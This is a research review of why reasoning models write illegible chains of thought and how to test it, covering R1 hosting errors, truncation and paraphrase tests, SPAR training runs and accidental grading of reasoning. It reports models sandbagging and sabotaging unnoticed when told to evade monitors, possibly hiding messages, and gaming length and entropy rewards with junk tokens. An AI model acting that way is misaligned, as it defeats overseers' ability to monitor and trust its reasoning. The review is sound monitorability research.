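The results for R1 now look doubtful. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various companies that host open-weight models, and nostalgebraist suspected that some of these companies had set R1 up badly. The worst excerpts resembled "token soup", a nearly random mixture of words that could also appear in R1's final answers on a faulty server. They looked quite different from o3's odd language. Jose recalled that the hosts returning legible text seemed to be running quantised copies of R1, which store the model's weights less precisely.

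In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each, but switched the host from Targon to Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same 8-bit precision.

| R1's results | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (new run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
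| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new chains of thought scored above 5. On questions where the original text had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. nostalgebraist concluded that if one of the two copies of R1 was defective, it was Targon's.

Jose found *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* convincing and accepted in a reply that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that the right approach would have been to test how well each host's copy performed instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels. Jose still thinks, though not confidently, that the experiments on QwQ suggest models make some use of illegible reasoning, and that those results depend less on the host.

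Jose also argued that illegible text might be more useful than no text, even if legible text would be better still. nostalgebraist agreed that these are separate questions. The new run addresses only whether R1 did better with legible reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was also no better than stopping early, but did not test this.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes further difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems with using language models to grade it. Its author commented on Jose's post that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context. Jose had also heard that the grader scored some legible but difficult reasoning too high, but considered this a smaller problem than the hosting.

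Doubts about hosting also weaken the comparison between R1 and its base model. Unless the servers ran both models equally well, DeepSeek-V3's legible text is not good evidence that reinforcement learning changed R1.

### What truncation removes

Truncation has a basic flaw even with a properly hosted model, because it can remove useful text along with filler. One commenter on Jose's post gave the example of a made-up chain of thought that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12. The model adds 43 and 29 to get 72, writes "marinade marinade 72+86 marinade 158", and after more strange words adds 12 to reach 170. If the text is cut off just before the first "marinade", the model must do the last two sums without writing anything down, so accuracy could fall even though "marinade" did nothing. Deleting only the strange words would leave all three sums in place.

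Jose repeated the truncation test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks lose less legible text just before the first strange passage, but the cut still removes everything after that passage, including any sensible steps. Letting QwQ reason further after the cut wouldn't have solved the problem, because it often wrote at least as much again.

Truncating a chain of thought can also lower accuracy in itself. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four frontier models on competition mathematics problems under token limits. A Gemini model got 67% right with no reasoning but 17% with a truncated chain of thought. Grok was much less sensitive, scoring 83% with 10% of the usual tokens. A drop in QwQ's accuracy might therefore reflect how that model handles unfinished reasoning. A useful control would cut legible chains of thought at the same points and compare the drops in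 accuracy.

The commenter proposed having a capable language model delete only the nonsensical words, and expected little loss of accuracy. Jose replied that the models available at the time couldn't reliably identify which words mattered. One garbled passage ended with "leading possibly to three product calculation", and three was the correct answer. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it replied only that it was confused. If a model deleted "three" along with the gibberish, the resulting drop in accuracy would make the gibberish seem more useful than it was.

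### Replacement, paraphrase and three measures

Replacing a strange passage with dots avoids some of these problems because it leaves later steps in place. Accuracy should fall if the model used the passage's meaning, and stay about the same if the passage only provided extra computation. The researcher must match the number of tokens rather than count dots, since a run of 16 dots may be a single token. Trying several fillers also helps, because some can lower accuracy by themselves, as scrambled numbers and letters did for DeepSeek V3.

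Paraphrasing a chain of thought tests whether its exact wording matters. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of clipped English, but it may lose a private sense of a word such as "watchers". A loop such as "disclaim disclaim" is even harder to paraphrase because the paraphraser has no clear meaning to preserve.

Liu and colleagues turned these interventions into three measures for whole chains of thought. Each compares two probabilities of the model's original answer, one of them after an intervention. For two probabilities $a$ and $b$, let

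$$S(a,b) = \frac{\log a - \log b}{-(\log a + \log b)}$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the answer after the original chain of thought. The other probabilities are $p_{\text{none}}$ with no chain of thought, $p_{\text{other}}$ after an equally long one about an unrelated problem, and $p_{\text{para}}$ after a paraphrase. The measures are

$$\text{Necessity} = S(p,\, p_{\text{none}})$$

$$\text{Substantivity} = S(p,\, p_{\text{other}})$$

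$$\text{Paraphrasability} = S(p_{\text{para}},\, p)$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90% after its own chain of thought and 10% with none. Necessity is then 0.91. If the probability is also 90% when unrelated text replaces the chain of thought, substantivity is 0, which suggests that the model needs some text in that position but not the content of the chain of thought. If replacing the chain of thought with a paraphrase lowers the probability to 50%, paraphrasability is −0.74.

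When a model is almost certain of its answer, even a small disturbance can produce an extreme score, so these scores do not measure how much accuracy the model loses. If the probability of the answer falls from 99% to 90%, the paraphrasability is −0.83, although the answer is still very likely. A fall from 50% to 25% gives only −0.33.

Liu and colleagues expected each of their pathologies to produce a different pattern:

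| Chain of thought | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded reasoning | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised reasoning | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Post-hoc rationalisation | About 0 | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The measures were tested on copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think fine-tuned to show each pathology. The tasks were to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, to calculate dates, and to find the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. All three are hard without written reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of the problems without it and at least 92.5% with it. Each fine-tuned copy was trained on 5,000 examples per task. The examples for encoded reasoning replaced numbers and key words according to a fixed codebook.

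Liu and colleagues compared the scores with those from before fine-tuning using Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread. Necessity detected post-hoc rationalisation, paraphrasability detected encoded reasoning, and substantivity detected internalised reasoning. A different paraphrasing model gave similar results. The sign of encoded reasoning was clearest early in training and faded later on the grid task, and substantivity scores didn't always match predictions for encoded reasoning. Some of these irregularities may have arisen because the models with encoded or internalised reasoning had trouble staying accurate.

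These tests were fairly easy. The model with post-hoc rationalisation had the answer in its prompt, and the answer stayed there when Liu and colleagues removed the chain of thought, so necessity was almost bound to be low. The model with internalised reasoning had learned to write about unrelated problems, so replacing its reasoning with similar text changed little. A model that picked up a habit by itself during reinforcement learning might be harder to diagnose.

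Liu and colleagues also warn that removing or replacing text may push some models further out of distribution than others, which can inflate the scores. A score for a whole chain of thought can also hide a short strange passage. If 5% of the text is useless repetition and the rest is a sound proof, the chain should still look necessary, substantive and paraphrasable. To find out what the repetition does, a researcher would have to apply the same interventions to that passage alone.

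### Retraining on cleaned traces

Edits to a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy simply because the text looks unfamiliar. The post *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* reports that accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell by 7% when an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks, with no paraphrasing. A similar drop after deleting strange words would therefore be weak evidence that those words carried meaning.

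The proposed remedy is to train the model on edited text so that such text is no longer unfamiliar. A researcher collects chains of thought and makes a second version without the strange text, then trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the cleaned version. If the strange text carried nothing useful, the two copies should be about equally accurate.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* applied this method to paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct solutions that the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for math problems. The base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned from the paraphrases almost as well as from the originals. Results were slightly worse when Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased one piece of text at a time, which made the style less consistent.

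This is good evidence that the model's mathematical reasoning didn't depend much on a code hidden in its wording. It is not conclusive, because a paraphrase may leave part of a code intact. The experimenter argued in a comment that the paraphrases had probably broken at least a fifth of any such code. If so, even if the code caused the whole gap, the full code would add at most five times that gap, or about 7 percentage points. Having a written chain of thought added more than 50 points.

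The post also reports that training a weaker base model on text with a random 5% of the words removed slightly reduced its accuracy, and that removing 20% reduced it much more. Training on an empty chain of thought, or on counting from 1 to 3,000, worked poorly. Random deletion could serve as a baseline for judging how much content strange words carry. If they make up 5% of the text, and removing them reduces accuracy less than removing a random 5%, they probably carry less content than an average word.

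Claude's reasoning in this experiment was ordinary English, so the results don't show what would happen with text like QwQ's or o3's. In a comment on Jose's post, the experimenter predicted with 90% confidence that, for any of the models Jose had studied, removing the illegible content and retraining would lower performance by no more than 3%. The experimenter added that careful editing could probably keep the drop below 1%. On this view, a word isn't useful if it helps a model only because the model expects to see it.

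Jose planned to try this but never did, and expected a loss of more than 3% where the text was at least as illegible as o3's average. The two predictions don't directly contradict each other, because Jose's study did not include o3, and Jose considered about half of R1's and QwQ's chains of thought fairly legible. An experiment on QwQ could support the 3% limit without showing what function o3's words served.

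Caleb Biddulph suggested a similar experiment in the same comments. Besides training on a version with the illegible tokens deleted, a researcher could train on one with dots in their place. If the model recovered with dots but not with deletion, the illegible text had been useful mainly for the extra computation. If it recovered with neither, the text had probably carried content.

Recovery after retraining is hard to interpret, because the retrained model may learn to solve the problems differently. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained models from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problems it accompanied. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Position* (2025) describes a similar result for pretrained models, which did better when fine-tuned on wrong intermediate steps with right final answers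 than when fine-tuned on correct steps. A model trained on cleaned text could therefore reach the same accuracy even if the original model had relied on the deleted words.

The style of the cleaned text can also affect the result. *Shape of Thought* reports that models learned better from human solutions after a language model had paraphrased them, apparently because the new wording was closer to what the models would write. If a language model cleans the traces, this benefit could hide a loss of content. The fairest comparison would use the same language model to lightly rewrite both versions, keeping the strange words in one and removing them from the other.

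### Word counts and Zipf's law

Statistical tests don't edit the text, so they avoid the problem of unfamiliarity. The simplest one checks whether the words follow Zipf's law, which 1a3orn expects of words a model uses for thinking. If the test works, a new language will follow the law and meaningless filler will not.

Unfortunately, meaningless text can show it too. Imagine someone pressing 26 letter keys and a space bar at random. With each additional letter, a particular word becomes 27 times rarer, while the number of possible words becomes 26 times larger. A word's frequency $f$ therefore falls with its rank $r$ approximately as

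$$f \propto r^{-\log 27 / \log 26} \approx r^{-1.01}$$

Word frequencies in randomly typed text follow nearly the same pattern as in human languages, although they fall in steps because all words of the same length are equally likely. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg's tests could still tell random typing from real text. A language model's stray words are a different kind of nonsense, because they come from a vocabulary learned from human text, whose frequencies already roughly follow Zipf's law.

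Word counts also don't depend on word order. Shuffling the words of a proof would destroy the argument but leave the counts the same. Measures that depend on order, such as the entropy of each word given the preceding text, avoid this problem.

Text that fails the test isn't necessarily meaningless either. A short algebraic derivation repeats "x" and "=" far more than ordinary prose repeats its most common words, but every symbol matters. And if odd words are scattered through mostly normal English, the English will dominate the counts, while counting only the odd words leaves too few to fit a curve reliably. Zipf's law may help flag extreme loops, which are easy to spot anyway, but it can't separate content from filler.

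Checking whether a word's use depends on the subject is more informative. A word that means "grader" should appear mainly when the model is reasoning about grading, as "watchers" seems to in o3's reasoning. "Marinade" shows no such link, since it was about as common on science questions as in alignment tests. This check can mislead too, because a useless loop may appear mainly when the model is stuck, which may happen more often on some subjects.

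### Asking the model what a term means

If a model has given a word a private meaning, it might be able to define the word when asked. Getting the same definition in many separate conversations would support the efficiency and drift views. On the imitation view, the definition should match the word's ordinary meaning. If the word is a useless by-product or filler, the definitions should be inconsistent.

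nostalgebraist's attempt with o3, which ended in a long loop, gives some weak evidence that the words had no meaning the model could report. Bronson Schoen objects that o3 writes its reasoning in a separate channel from the one in which it reads a user's message. A word might work one way in o3's own reasoning and look like nonsense in a prompt. People also often use words correctly without being able to define them, so a model's failure to explain a term doesn't prove that the term is filler.

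Language models readily invent plausible explanations, so a confident definition is not reliable evidence either. A researcher could check by also asking the model to define odd words that it never uses. If those definitions are just as consistent, its definitions of "vantage" or "marinade" are weak evidence. A definition that passes this check can then replace the word in the chain of thought. If accuracy holds with the definition but falls with an unrelated phrase, the model was probably using something close to that meaning.

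### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts if a researcher changes only the strange text. "Loss" means that accuracy falls below its level with the original text by more than unfamiliar wording alone would cause. The efficiency and drift views share a column because, under both, the words have a meaning the model uses. To distinguish these two views, a researcher would need to count the tokens saved and compare separate training runs.

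| Test | Efficient or drifted language | Human shorthand | Useless by-product | Filler that adds computation | Context refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it and keep the later text | Loss | Loss if the words carry content | No loss | Small loss | Little or no loss |
| Delete it and let the model continue | Loss, unless the model restates the content | Loss, unless the model restates the content | No loss | Small loss, unless the model writes more | Loss when the model is stuck |
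| Cut the text there and demand an answer | Loss | Loss | Loss if useful steps followed | Loss | Loss if the model had not yet recovered |
| Replace it with the same number of dots | Loss | Loss | No loss | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| Rewrite it in plain English | No loss if the paraphraser knows the private meanings | No loss | No loss | No loss if the length stays the same | No loss if the break stays as long |
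| Retrain without it | Loss, unless the model learns another method | Loss, unless the model learns another method | No loss | Small loss, which dots should prevent | Loss on problems where the model gets stuck |
| Count words by subject | Use depends on the subject | Use resembles that in human notes | No link to the subject, except through getting stuck | No link to the subject | Blocks follow failed attempts |
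| Ask for a definition | Consistent, if the model can report it | The usual human meaning | Nothing consistent | Nothing consistent | Nothing consistent |

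## Whether training pressure alone makes reasoning text denser or harder to read

To find out why a model writes strange text, researchers have to change one pressure in training and see how the text changes. The fullest set of such runs comes from a project in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The SPAR team hoped to produce small models whose reasoning was illegible but still helped them reach their answers, so that other researchers could study them. The team only partly succeeded, because some models wrote illegible text but didn't seem to use it to reach their answers.

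The team started with two models, of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. It then trained them with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Big-Math, a larger set that includes olympiad problems. A typical step used 128 questions, with five attempts at each. To save computing power, the team trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

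### Token budgets

For the runs on length, the team trained the larger model on Big-Math with this reward:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{budget}} - n|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\alpha$ was usually 0.002. The prompt included an instruction to finish as close to the budget as possible. A response 100 tokens over or under the budget loses 0.2, and one 500 tokens off loses 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer.

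One training run mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model still wrote about 270 tokens when the budget was 10. Its accuracy on those problems was only slightly lower, at 86.5% compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. With the larger budget, it sometimes filled the space with a second problem it had made up.

Training did more damage when the team tightened the budget to 50 tokens on every problem for about 30,000 examples. The model mostly stopped doing useful computation and adjusted its responses to be exactly 50 tokens long. In long runs of this kind, even the training reward could fall. GRPO's rescaling may be partly responsible, because when every answer in a group is wrong, a 50-token answer can get a large advantage over a 60-token one.

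The team then stopped penalising misses of up to $w$ tokens:

$$r_w = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha \max(0,\ |n_{\text{budget}} - n| - w)$$

This worked somewhat better in long runs. In one, $w$ was 50 and the budget range fell gradually from 300–500 tokens to 0–200. After 30,000 problems, the model wrote about 180 tokens per response, almost regardless of the exact budget. Its accuracy was 47%, down from a peak of 80%. The reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent. The model tended to plan its calculations in the chain of thought and carry them out in the body of the response, so it had partly moved its reasoning instead of compressing it. The team found no good example of dense, illegible reasoning that worked.

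Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with an ordinary length penalty in *Selective Latent Thinking*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and deducted 0.005 from the reward for every token. The table shows the model's performance on four sets of arithmetic problems before this training and after 50 steps.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
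|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 29.4 | 53.9% | 35.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 | 39.5 | 15.3% | 8.1% |
| MultiArith | 41.3 | 17.7 | 97.8% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP | 40.1 | 16.6 | 64.3% | 54.3% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of written reasoning is not enough, and propose replacing predictable stretches of it with internal vectors. But their penalty was large enough that shorter reasoning raised the reward even when accuracy fell. On GSM8K, writing 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 to the average reward, while losing 18.3 points of accuracy subtracted only 0.183, so the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. With a much smaller penalty, the same changes would have lowered it. It is also unclear from the token counts whether the model clipped its sentences or left out whole steps.

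Compressed text can work reasonably well when a model learns it from examples. Xie and colleagues also give results for TokenSkip, an existing method that drops less informative tokens. With it, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 164 tokens per problem instead of 280, and its accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 80.1%. A model about the size of SPAR's larger one can evidently reason in fewer tokens without its accuracy collapsing. No such style emerged in the budget runs, perhaps because the starting model almost never wrote that way.

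Removing some tokens also hurts accuracy much less than removing others. When Xie and colleagues replaced random short stretches of Qwen3-4B's reasoning with single vectors, accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they spared the numbers, it fell only to 51.8%, although this also left about 80% of the original length instead of 30%. Connecting words are therefore the obvious tokens to drop under a length penalty. The clipped grammar of some production models fits this. DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs, and a commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* noticed an OpenAI model leaving out "the" and "is", as in "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely?" Such text is a little harder to read, but it is still ordinary language with words missing.

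The SPAR team found its failure somewhat reassuring because many companies use token budgets. But the runs were short. At 128 questions per step, 30,000 problems take about 234 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it would have gone only about 15% as far. The models were also small and started from R1's mostly readable style.

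### Nonsense that the models ignored

Raising the sampling temperature did make the text stranger. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that is normally a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 10,000 times less likely. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, so the model will pick one of them fairly often.

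The SPAR team trained models on GSM8K at this temperature, with a small bonus for unpredictable text. Accuracy rose or held steady while more and more odd tokens appeared. Few or none appeared at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus. The odd tokens seemed to do nothing, because the passages between them contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. The team judged this by reading the text and did not test it by deleting the tokens and retraining the model.

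Several tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and 并不意味 ("does not mean"), turned up in multiple runs with different random seeds. Purely random drift would not produce this overlap, but the words didn't look useful. Something else probably made them more likely, such as the starting model's own probabilities. The team proposed checking this in future work.

Few developers would train at such a high temperature, which also garbles the final answers. But after training on about 64,000 Big-Math problems at a temperature of 1.5, this time without the bonus, the smaller model wrote some nonsense even at a temperature of 1, and still answered correctly. A control model trained at a temperature of 1 complicates the comparison, because its wrong answers were less legible than those of the high-temperature model. The team could not explain why.

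One commenter expected models to learn to use such nonsense with longer training. If the odd tokens appear anyway, a model that sometimes uses them in context should get at least slightly more reward than one that never does. Experiments would then seem to contradict each other, because the gibberish would be useless, replaceable with plain words, or necessary to the model, depending on how far training had gone. The SPAR runs ended too early to test this.

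The team also reversed the KL penalty, so that reward increased as the model's word choices moved away from the reference model's. The models often solved the problem in legible text and then added junk, in one case hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation, rather than finding a new language to reason in.

Junk tokens were an easy way to earn the bonus. Suppose the coefficient is −0.05 and the model always writes a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the simple form of the penalty, that token adds about 0.35 to the reward. A few such tokens can earn as much as a correct answer, and at the end of a response they don't interfere with the reasoning. When the team lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, the output of models with the same coefficient often stayed fully legible, probably because they rarely sampled unlikely tokens that training could then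 reinforce. When asked about the junk tokens they had just written, models could not explain them and described similar but different tokens.

The commenter williawa described a run in which a minimum length seemed to cause gibberish. williawa was training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to forecast prediction market outcomes. The task was too hard for reasoning to help much, so the chains of thought got shorter. To stop this, williawa penalised responses in proportion to how far they fell outside a target length range.

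| Target length | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| 600 tokens, plus or minus 400 | Normal |
| 1,000 tokens, plus or minus 200 | Strange |
| About 1,600 tokens, the model's average before training | Complete gibberish |

When training made the model write more, it produced strange sentences such as "market sometimes react on delays when questioned as it's something mobile generally expect". Gibberish appeared sooner at higher temperatures. williawa suggests that a model with nothing useful to add fills the space with whatever does no harm. The evidence is anecdotal, since williawa had deleted the logs and could show only one full example. If it holds up, it would count against the idea that pressure for brevity is the main cause of strange text.

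### Information per token

The efficiency view predicts that trained reasoning packs more information into each token. A LessWrong user tested this roughly by counting how often each token appeared and computing the entropy of those frequencies:

$$H = -\sum_w f(w) \log_2 f(w)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the share of the text made up of token $w$. $H$ is highest when a text uses all its tokens equally often. A model that packs as much information as possible into each token should rely less on a few predictable ones, which would raise $H$.

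Trained reasoning text was less dense, as measured by entropy per token, in two Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than that of an instruction-tuned version prompted to think before answering. This is equivalent to choosing from a set of equally likely tokens that is 38% smaller. With Qwen3-8B, trained reasoning also had lower entropy than ordinary answers, prompted reasoning and text continued by the base model.

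The user did not consider this strong evidence. Text written for people has stylistic variety in its adjectives and phrasing, which raises entropy without conveying much. Reinforcement learning might first remove that variety and later make the remaining text denser, so entropy would fall and then rise. Testing this would require checkpoints from a single training run, and the user found no public model with enough of them.

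The measure also ignores word order, so it gives only an upper limit on the information in the text. A model reciting a memorised Bible would produce text with fairly high entropy by this count, although each word would be almost certain given the words before it. Reasoning about a single problem also repeats the same names and numbers, which lowers entropy whether or not the grammar is clipped. The comparison didn't vary the length penalty, which is the supposed cause of dense packing. It is therefore modest evidence that these Qwen models were not writing dense code, and it doesn't measure readability, since a loop such as "disclaim disclaim" has very low entropy but is unreadable.

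### Whether drift is the default

Companies train their production models for much longer than any of these experiments ran, but they disclose little about how. Bronson Schoen and nostalgebraist draw opposite conclusions from what is available. Schoen holds that outcome-based training makes word meanings drift unless developers prevent it, and that it also compresses the text because everyone uses some kind of length penalty. nostalgebraist holds that these changes are unusual, and that o3 and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI's other models are the exceptions.

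Schoen's best evidence is the change in o3's vocabulary during capabilities training. Schoen also cites Meta's report of gibberish in CWM, DeepSeek's complaint that R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning. That script made up 0.55% of tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

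These figures are good evidence that reasoning text can change sharply between models from one company, but weaker evidence of semantic drift, because a foreign word that keeps its normal meaning hasn't drifted and could be translated back into English.

nostalgebraist compares o3 with other companies' models. On one chemistry question, R1 wrote full sentences about which carbon atom carried the fluorine, while o3 wrote lines such as "But vantage illusions parted." nostalgebraist had seen nothing as strange from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi or several other families. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some have probably had more reinforcement learning, so neither ability nor the amount of training seems to require such text.

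OpenAI's models also have verbal habits outside their chains of thought. nostalgebraist noticed that one version of GPT-5.2 kept announcing how it would handle a tense conversation, with phrases like "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". This suggests that the habits come from something particular to how OpenAI trains its models.

There is now little doubt that o3 uses its odd words often. 1a3orn first thought that the published excerpts might be one-in-1,000 cases, picked for their strangeness. A commenter replied that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in web text, and that "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in alignment tests. 1a3orn then accepted that the words were very common, but still counts o3 and GPT-5 as a single piece of evidence.

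Schoen makes two objections to nostalgebraist's comparison. First, nobody outside Google or xAI knows whether those companies trained their models' reasoning to be readable, so the legibility of Gemini and Grok is no evidence either way. Second, blaming each strange model on a flaw in its own training can explain any case afterwards but can't predict new ones. For example, it didn't predict that GPT-5.3-Codex would be strange.

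nostalgebraist raises a similar problem for Schoen's view. Schoen cited R1 as an illegible model on the basis of Arun Jose's survey. When nostalgebraist replied that R1 was normally legible, Schoen answered that DeepSeek had taken steps to make it so. If illegible text supports the view and legible text only shows hidden pressure, no observation of a finished model can count against it. Pressure on the reasoning doesn't always make it more legible, either. By Schoen's own account, o3's worst repetition came from its safety training.

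Both objections are fair, and they leave little usable evidence from models whose training is secret. R1-Zero should be the best test case, because DeepSeek described its training and did not score the wording. But the evidence on it conflicts. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's text hard to read, whereas Jose's survey rated it barely less legible than R1's. The survey's ratings would imply that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable hardly helped, but the comparison is unreliable because nostalgebraist found hosting problems with R1.

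### Readable Claude traces and accidental grading

Claude models write reasoning that is easy to read. According to Schoen, it lacks even the light clipping that a length penalty should encourage, such as "linter complaining" for "The linter is complaining". Schoen suspects that Anthropic has in effect always trained Claude's reasoning to look good, intentionally or not. Earlier, nostalgebraist treated the newer Claude models as evidence that reasoning can stay readable without direct supervision.

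Accidental grading has weakened that evidence. The table lists Anthropic's disclosures, as reported by Redwood Research, and OpenAI's, from *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and the commentary on it.

| Models | Accidental exposure of the chain of thought to the reward |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes, disclosed after a miscommunication |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier error, in a small number of episodes near the end of training |
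| Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A later error, in about 8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts |
| GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | No |

It is unclear whether exposure in 8% of episodes could have kept Claude's reasoning readable. nostalgebraist doubts that a grader with no instructions about the reasoning would do more for legibility than the fine-tuning that didn't help o3. But if nothing rewards strange words and they spread only by chance, a weak but steady preference for plain English might stop them.

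OpenAI tested whether its mistake had caused harm. It compared grades given with and without access to the chain of thought, and tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain facts about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Neither test showed a clear effect. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found the same score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

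In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains how a small effect could have gone unnoticed. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those, about 15 attempts in every million would be penalized. That is too few to change the average grade, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

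Training runs are so large that even rare effects are hard to dismiss. The reviewer guesses that this run involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grades, 1.5 billion tokens would have received a different reward. The same two tests could also fail to detect a slight preference for tidy prose, and neither measured legibility.

Redwood Research also thinks that the ordinary practices of fine-tuning new models on the output of older ones and rewarding pleasing answers may matter more than accidental grading. A model that avoided accidental grading, as GPT-5.5 did, can therefore still write reasoning shaped by other pressures.

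### Legibility and monitorability in newer models

A chain of thought can be legible without being monitorable, as when a model plans sabotage but writes a neat paragraph about something else. o3's "we can sabotage in more direct way" is clumsy English, but a monitor would easily notice it. Reports on the newest models mostly cover monitorability, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether training has made the text stranger.

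OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results don't show that its prose is hard to follow, since a model with better control over its reasoning could just as well write clearer text that leaves out the information a monitor needs.

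A critic argues in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that OpenAI is too confident that Astra can't hide messages in ordinary text. In its overview, OpenAI claims only that it has seen no evidence of this, which is limited reassurance because well-hidden messages would leave little evidence.

The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses an architecture called "recurrent depth" and that its internal traces are much less legible than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview mentions neither point, so these claims need better confirmation. "Internal traces" could also refer to computation that never becomes text. If so, Astra would need to write down fewer intermediate steps, and its written reasoning could become less informative without any change in wording.

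There is little evidence about the wording of reasoning in OpenAI's other recent models. A commenter on 1a3orn's post found two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 with none of o3's odd words, although their general style resembled o3's. Schoen says that the reasoning of newer models in the GPT-5 line reads much more like ordinary assistant prose, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI applied pressure to it. nostalgebraist could instead conclude that o3's style was a fault and that better training removed it.

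### What would count against each side

nostalgebraist has named some observations that would be surprising. One is a Claude model as illegible as o3, and another is the gap in legibility between Anthropic and OpenAI closing. Another participant in the discussion, who leans the same way, said that even completely illegible reasoning from OpenAI's models would not establish a default. That person would want to see the same thing in other companies' models. For 1a3orn, too, the evidence would have to come from outside the o3 line.

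Schoen's position is harder to test against finished models, but Schoen has said the missing evidence is an example of outcome-based training that kept word meanings stable without special measures. A long run with a fully disclosed history and stable meanings would be such an example. The SPAR runs don't qualify because they were short and tested general readability instead of the meanings of particular words.

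A decisive experiment would therefore control a model's whole training history. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on plain, readable reasoning and the other on reasoning full of odd words. They would then train each copy for around 10,000 steps on problems with checkable answers, without any training on human preferences that could affect the reasoning. They would repeat this with several random seeds. Some runs would add a length penalty. In others, a grader with no instructions about style would see the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, as happened at Anthropic.

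The predictions below follow from the two positions, though neither Schoen nor nostalgebraist has put them in this form.

| Run | If drift is the default | If the starting style and setup decide |
|---|---|---|
| Readable start, outcome reward only | Words gain private senses in most runs | Text stays readable in most runs |
| Readable start, with a length penalty | Private senses, and clipped grammar too | Clipped grammar of a kind people use |
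| Strange start, outcome reward only | Stays strange and keeps changing | Stays strange |
| Readable start, grader sees 8% of the reasoning | Clearly more readable than without the grader | Little difference |

The first row matters most. To measure it, the researchers would compare how successive checkpoints continue the same ambiguous sentences, because a legibility score would miss ordinary words used in private senses. They would also compare the text's token count with that of a plain-English rewrite to see whether it had become denser. If private senses appeared, retraining on cleaned text at several checkpoints would show whether the model had come to rely on them, as the commenter on the SPAR project expected.

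Few groups outside the large companies could afford such runs with a capable model. For less money, those companies could publish legibility grades for random samples of reasoning from models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and list every training stage in which the model learned to imitate chains of thought or had its own scored.
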